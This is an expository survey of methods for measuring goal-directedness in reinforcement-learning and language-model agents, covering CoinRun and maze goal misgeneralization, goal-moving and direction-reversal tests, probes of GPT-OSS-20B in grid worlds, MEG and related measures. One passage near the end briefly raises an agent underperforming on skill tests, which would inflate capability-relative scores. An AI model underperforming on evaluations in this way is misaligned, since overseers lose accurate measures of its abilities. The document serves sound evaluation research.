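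Langosco and colleagues found a similar result in a maze. They trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent kept going to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner did not always work. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

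In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not learn a fixed location. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of the 102 trials that did not require it to pass through the line first. With that many trials, the preference is clearly not due to chance. But the agent's paths during training could not have shown which feature it was following, because the reward was both yellow and a line.

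Moving the goal can rule out one explanation but leave others. The CoinRun agent might have been running to the right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, and either would make it ignore the coin. To separate these explanations, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

The agent was trained with PPO, which uses an actor (the policy) and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor nevertheless carried on past the wall, so an evaluator who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong destination.

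Some mistaken goals don't correspond to a place. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests for reward, with each chest using up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Its displacement toward keys would look purposeful in both settings. To expose the mistake, the evaluator has to change how useful the keys are.

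### Measuring the response to a moved goal

In a goal-moving test, the evaluator keeps the trained policy fixed. If training continued after the goal moved, the agent might learn the new location, and its movement would no longer show what it had learned before.

Let $m$ be the agent's mean final position with the goal at $g$, and $m'$ its mean final position with the goal at $g'$. A simple score for how far the agent follows the goal, constructed here for illustration, is

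$$F = \frac{(m' - m) \cdot (g' - g)}{\lVert g' - g \rVert^2}$$

The score is 1 if the final position moves exactly as the goal does, and 0 if it stays the same. An agent that ends at (40, 0) before the move and at (20, 20) after the goal moves to (0, 40) scores 0.5. An agent that goes to the goal's old position in half of its episodes and to the new one in the other half also scores 0.5, so a plot of the final positions is still useful for distinguishing the two cases.

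The rule for ending an episode can distort this score. When the goal is at (40, 0), the episode ends as soon as the policy that keeps walking east reaches it. When the goal has moved, the policy continues to (100, 0). Its score is −0.75, as if it were avoiding the goal. If the evaluator lets every episode run for 100 steps, the policy ends at (100, 0) both times and scores 0.

Moving the goal in the environment tests everything from perception to action. If the agent doesn't follow the goal, it may not have noticed it, or it may have noticed it and gone elsewhere. When the agent receives the goal's location as a separate input, the evaluator can change that input without changing the environment. This tests only whether the policy uses the input.

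### Reversing the direction signal

Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, designed agents with an input that an evaluator can alter in this way. In a maze, the straight line to the goal may point through a wall. Their method therefore trains a network $\psi$ that maps positions to vectors, using the agent's own experience of which places it reached from which. The policy receives the direction and distance from its current position $x$ to the goal $g$ in this learned space:

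$$d = \frac{\psi(g) - \psi(x)}{\lVert \psi(g) - \psi(x) \rVert}, \qquad r = \lVert \psi(g) - \psi(x) \rVert$$

The researchers tested whether trained policies used the learned direction $d$ by replacing it and keeping everything else the same, including the distance $r$ and the starting conditions. In one test, a robot that could push itself forward and turn, but not move sideways, navigated a U-shaped maze. The test covered three separately trained policies, 42 pairs of start and goal, and four initial headings for each pair, for a total of 504 cases. The robot succeeded in 45.8 percent of cases with the learned direction and 0.2 percent, or about one case, with the direction reversed. Success also fell substantially when the researchers supplied the direction to a different goal, a direction at right angles to the correct one, or zeros.

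In another test, a robot had to push a puck to a target, and $x$ in the formulas was the position of the puck. The researchers started the robot on each of four sides of the puck, so it often had to go around the puck before pushing. It succeeded in 35.9 percent of cases with the learned direction and 2.9 percent with the direction reversed. With the direction reversed, it still touched the puck frequently, so the reversal didn't simply stop it from moving or finding the puck. The robot had to push from the correct side in this test, whereas in the ball-pushing test with particle robots, almost any push sent the ball roughly the right way.

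These results are strong evidence that the policies depended on the direction signal, since nothing else had changed, but weaker evidence that the robots went wherever it pointed. A policy might fail with a reversed direction because it follows the signal away from the original goal, or because the combination of inputs is so unfamiliar that its behaviour breaks down. Displacement toward the substituted goal would be the most informative measurement. If the robot reached the wrong goal about as often as it normally reaches the right one, that would show it was following the signal.

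A related experiment by Swaminathan and colleagues comes closer to this. In a simpler maze, they replaced the final goal with either the midpoint of the shortest route or a point equally far from the start but off the route. They compared the new action with the original one over 20,000 pairs of start and goal for each of three policies. The average cosine between the two actions was 0.789 with the midpoint and −0.072 with the point off the route. The agent therefore pushed in much the same direction when the new target lay on the route it needed to take, but in a largely unrelated direction when the target lay off it. The experiment compared single actions, so it doesn't show where the agent would have ended up.

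The direction signal also helps the policy a good deal. Someone has to supply the goal's coordinates, and the network $\psi$ turns them into a direction, so the tests don't show whether the agent could recognise a goal by sight. Even with the correct signal, more than half of the maze attempts failed, so an agent can use information about the goal and still be unable to reach it.

### A language model in a grid world

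When an agent fails to reach the goal, the evaluator may want to know whether it was heading somewhere else or was trying to reach the goal and made mistakes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues investigated this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), using GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model was given a text map of a grid with walls and chose one move at a time. It made ten attempts on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from fully open to maze-like.

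The main measure was action accuracy, the share of moves that lay on a shortest route to the goal. It is closely related to geodesic progress, because on such a grid every correct move reduces the geodesic distance by 1, and every other move either increases it by 1 or runs into a wall and leaves it unchanged. An agent with 80 percent accuracy therefore averages between 0.6 and 0.8 cells of progress per move. The researchers stopped each attempt after 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route required. If every mistake is a step away from the goal, an agent needs about 83 percent accuracy to arrive in time, so a small fall in accuracy can cause a large fall in success.

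Accuracy fell roughly linearly with distance to the goal up to 20 moves, beyond which the estimates were noisy. Part of this decline comes from the grids, since long distances occur only on large grids or among many walls. Once the researchers controlled for grid size and wall density, distance mattered only on the larger grids. Accuracy ranged from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent on open grids to 66.6 percent in the most maze-like ones.

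Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without changing their difficulty. They reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal, all of which kept the shortest route the same length. An agent that tended to run right, like the one in CoinRun, would do much worse on a reflected grid. GPT-OSS-20B showed no statistically significant difference in any measure, so its success on the original grids didn't depend much on a preferred direction or corner.

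Other objects did affect its movement. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its incorrect moves went toward it. Some of those moves would lead toward the key by accident, so a more informative test offered two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of attempts, whereas an agent with no preference would do so in about half. It succeeded slightly less often than on matching grids without a key, 71.4 percent compared with 75.5 percent. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Measuring only its progress toward the goal would not have revealed this attraction.

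### Reading the agent's estimate of where the goal is

A move that is wrong on the real map may be sensible if the agent has misread it. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict specific information from a network's internal activity. Given the model's activity before it began to reason, a probe predicted whether each cell of the grid held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The best probes were right for about 70 percent of cells. Their estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were less than 2 cells off on average, even on the largest grids.

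The researchers then worked out the best moves on these decoded maps. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent on average were correct on the decoded one. They take this to suggest that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

One reason for caution is that two of the four possible moves are often correct on a fairly open grid, so a wrong move can match an inaccurate map by chance. The share was highest on such grids, at 88.4 percent, and lowest in the most maze-like ones, at 37.4 percent. Another is that the real grid predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did. The researchers attribute this to their method, which picks a single most likely cell for the agent and the goal. Allowing several candidate cells improved the match, but also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

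Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. Its predictions were usually close to the length of the model's path but not exact, which suggests that the model's activity contains a rough estimate of how far it still has to go. The probe identified the next move 66.5 percent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5 percent before reasoning and 25 percent for a random guess. The decoded map became less accurate after reasoning, so reasoning appeared to replace some of the information about the surroundings with information about the next move.

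A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers tested whether the model used what the probes had found. They moved the agent or the goal on the map and copied the resulting internal activity into a run with the original map. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at the positions in the text that held the map or came just before the answer. Replacing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The evidence that the model contains a map is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses the map the probes read to choose its moves.

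### How well a goal predicts the agent's actions

Several researchers have asked how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour, rather than how far the agent gets. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

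The evaluator first chooses a candidate goal and writes it as a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. From this they build a family of model policies that pursue the goal with different levels of competence:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,Q_\beta(s, a)}$$

Here $Q_\beta(s, a)$ is roughly the future utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$. When $\beta$ is 0, the model policy acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The evaluator finds the value of $\beta$ that best predicts the real agent, then measures how much better its predictions are than random guessing among the $|A|$ available actions:

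$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

The average is over the agent's own behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model policy does the same, and the average logarithm of its predicted probabilities is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2$, or −0.50. Random guessing gives $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

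The same formula gives the other values in this table, which compares a test where the cheese is equally likely to be on either side with one where it is always on the left.

| Behaviour of the mouse | Cheese on either side | Cheese always on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
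| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the cheese is always on the left, MEG gives a perfect score to a mouse that always turns left. MEG therefore needs a moving goal, just as displacement does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that testing an agent under interventions may help separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit its behaviour.

The last row shows that MEG does not distinguish between an agent that pursues the goal and one that avoids it. The researchers point out that an evaluator can add a minus sign to MEG when the agent does worse than chance. Progress already has such a sign.

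MEG also depends on how hard a goal is to reach. In a small grid world, enlarging the goal from one square to four lowered the MEG of the best policy. When many policies would reach the goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. A null model serves the same purpose for displacement, since it would predict more chance arrivals at a larger goal.

### Whether a policy looks optimal for anything

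To calculate MEG, an evaluator needs a candidate goal or a set of them. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that doesn't. It compares how likely a policy is to arise from pursuing some randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to arise from no reward at all:

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random reward, then a near-optimal policy})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}$$

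For example, in a world with two rooms, the agent can stay in its current room or switch to the other. This gives four possible policies, so a random choice picks each with probability 1/4. If each room is assigned a random reward for every step the agent spends there, the best policy is always to go to the better room and stay, and each room is equally likely to be the better one.

| Policy | Probability from a random reward | Probability from random choice | $G$ |
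|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the first room and stay | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Go to the second room and stay | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Keep switching rooms | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

An agent that shuttles back and forth or never moves scores 0 on $G$. But an agent that heads for the wrong room scores the same as one that heads for the right room, so $G$ can't detect goal misgeneralization.

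Larger worlds have too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to tell them apart. They define $G = p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability that a policy came from pursuing a reward. In the two-room world, the directed policies have $p = 2/3$, so $G = 2$, as before. A variant uses rewards in only a few places, to favour policies that look far ahead.

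In tests on random worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature for the classifier was whether the policy kept the agent in place. Policies that came from pursuing a reward did this less often. An evaluator might have found the same difference by checking for movement, although an agent should stay in place once it reaches a goal. The researchers present the method as preliminary.

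### Separating a lack of ability from a lack of direction

An agent that can't find its way may make no more progress toward a goal than one that isn't pursuing it. Arghal and colleagues encountered this problem when they hid the parts of the grid the agent had not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and toward known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, also backtracked needlessly, and its reasoning focused on its current position instead of its earlier moves. The researchers left these tests out of their main study because they couldn't separate limited ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

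Langosco and colleagues addressed this problem with a method that compares two explanations of a path, an "agent" heading for some square of a grid and a "device" following fixed rules about what is in front of it. They constructed paths of different types by hand. The probability of the agent explanation was 0.9999 both for paths that led to the real goal and for paths that led to its old location. It was 0.067 for a policy that followed one fixed route and moved at random when off it. The method detected purposeful movement toward the wrong place, but only on a small grid where the researchers could list every possible goal.

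A different solution is to measure performance relative to capability. As Arghal and colleagues describe it, a 2025 study of language models by Tom Everitt and colleagues took this approach and found that goal-directedness was distinct from performance. The general idea can be written as

$$\frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance its abilities allow} - \text{random performance}}$$

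Two robots might each reach 40 percent of their goals, where a random policy would reach none. Suppose separate tests of steering, map reading and memory suggest that one robot should be able to reach 80 percent and the other only 40. The ratio of actual to predicted success is then 0.5 for the more capable robot and 1 for the other. Their displacement might look much the same, but the more capable robot isn't making full use of its abilities to reach the goal.

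The denominator is hard to estimate because evaluators have to predict how well an agent could do if it combined skills they tested separately. If the agent also underperforms on those tests, the estimate of its ability will be too low and the ratio too high.

The table compares what an evaluator needs for each approach.

| Measure | Candidate goal | Information about the agent | Other requirements |
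|---|---|---|---|
| Progress or projected displacement | one location | first and last positions | a null model for comparison |
| Goal-moving test | at least two locations | final positions for each | control over the goal or its signal |
| MEG | one goal or a set of them | action probabilities, or many recorded episodes | the ability to run other policies in the environment |
| Xu and Rivera's ratio | none | the policy, or features of it | many policies trained on random rewards |
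| Performance relative to capability | one task | results on the task and on separate skill tests | a prediction of what the skills allow |

Displacement needs the least information, so an evaluator can calculate it for a robot whose policy they can't inspect. The other measures capture behaviour that final positions don't show. For example, an agent that heads for the goal and gets stuck against a wall has little displacement, but its MEG may still be high because the goal predicts its actions well. MEG is much harder to calculate in complex environments, and MacDermott and colleagues tested it only in small ones.

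### The objection that goals depend on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. According to Arghal and colleagues, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural measures break down when several goals fit the evidence, when goals are coarse, under uncertainty, and when several agents interact.

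Each of these can arise in navigation. Before the wall became permeable, the CoinRun agent's paths fitted both "go right" and "go to the wall". An instruction to go to the kitchen is coarse, so an agent that stops just inside the door may be scored as having arrived or as being 3 metres short, depending on which point the evaluator chose. An agent that is uncertain about its surroundings may walk straight to where it wrongly believes the goal is. A crowd may carry a robot toward a goal that the robot is not pursuing.

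Dennett's view, on which MEG is based, leads to a similar conclusion. As Xu and Rivera explain it, there is no fact independent of the observer about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. We can only judge how well that description fits its behaviour.

A measure can be objective if the evaluator states what it is relative to. Two people who use the same candidate goal, alternatives and starting positions will calculate the same MEG or progress, apart from sampling error. On this view, "the agent is goal-directed" is incomplete, much as "the agent is 40 units away" is incomplete without a reference point. Others can check a more specific claim, such as "the agent's final position follows the coin when the coin moves".

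This reply is limited because the choice of candidates still determines what the evaluator can find. MacDermott and colleagues note that a low score may mean only that nobody measured the variable the agent's goal concerns. Conversely, if the candidate goals can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since its goal could be to act as it does. They therefore recommend treating MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and not treating a lack of evidence as proof that there is no goal.

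Looking inside the agent doesn't avoid the problem entirely. The grid-world probes could find the agent, the goal, walls and open space because the researchers had chosen those labels in advance. A useless key also influenced the model's movement, but a probe trained only on those labels could not have detected it.
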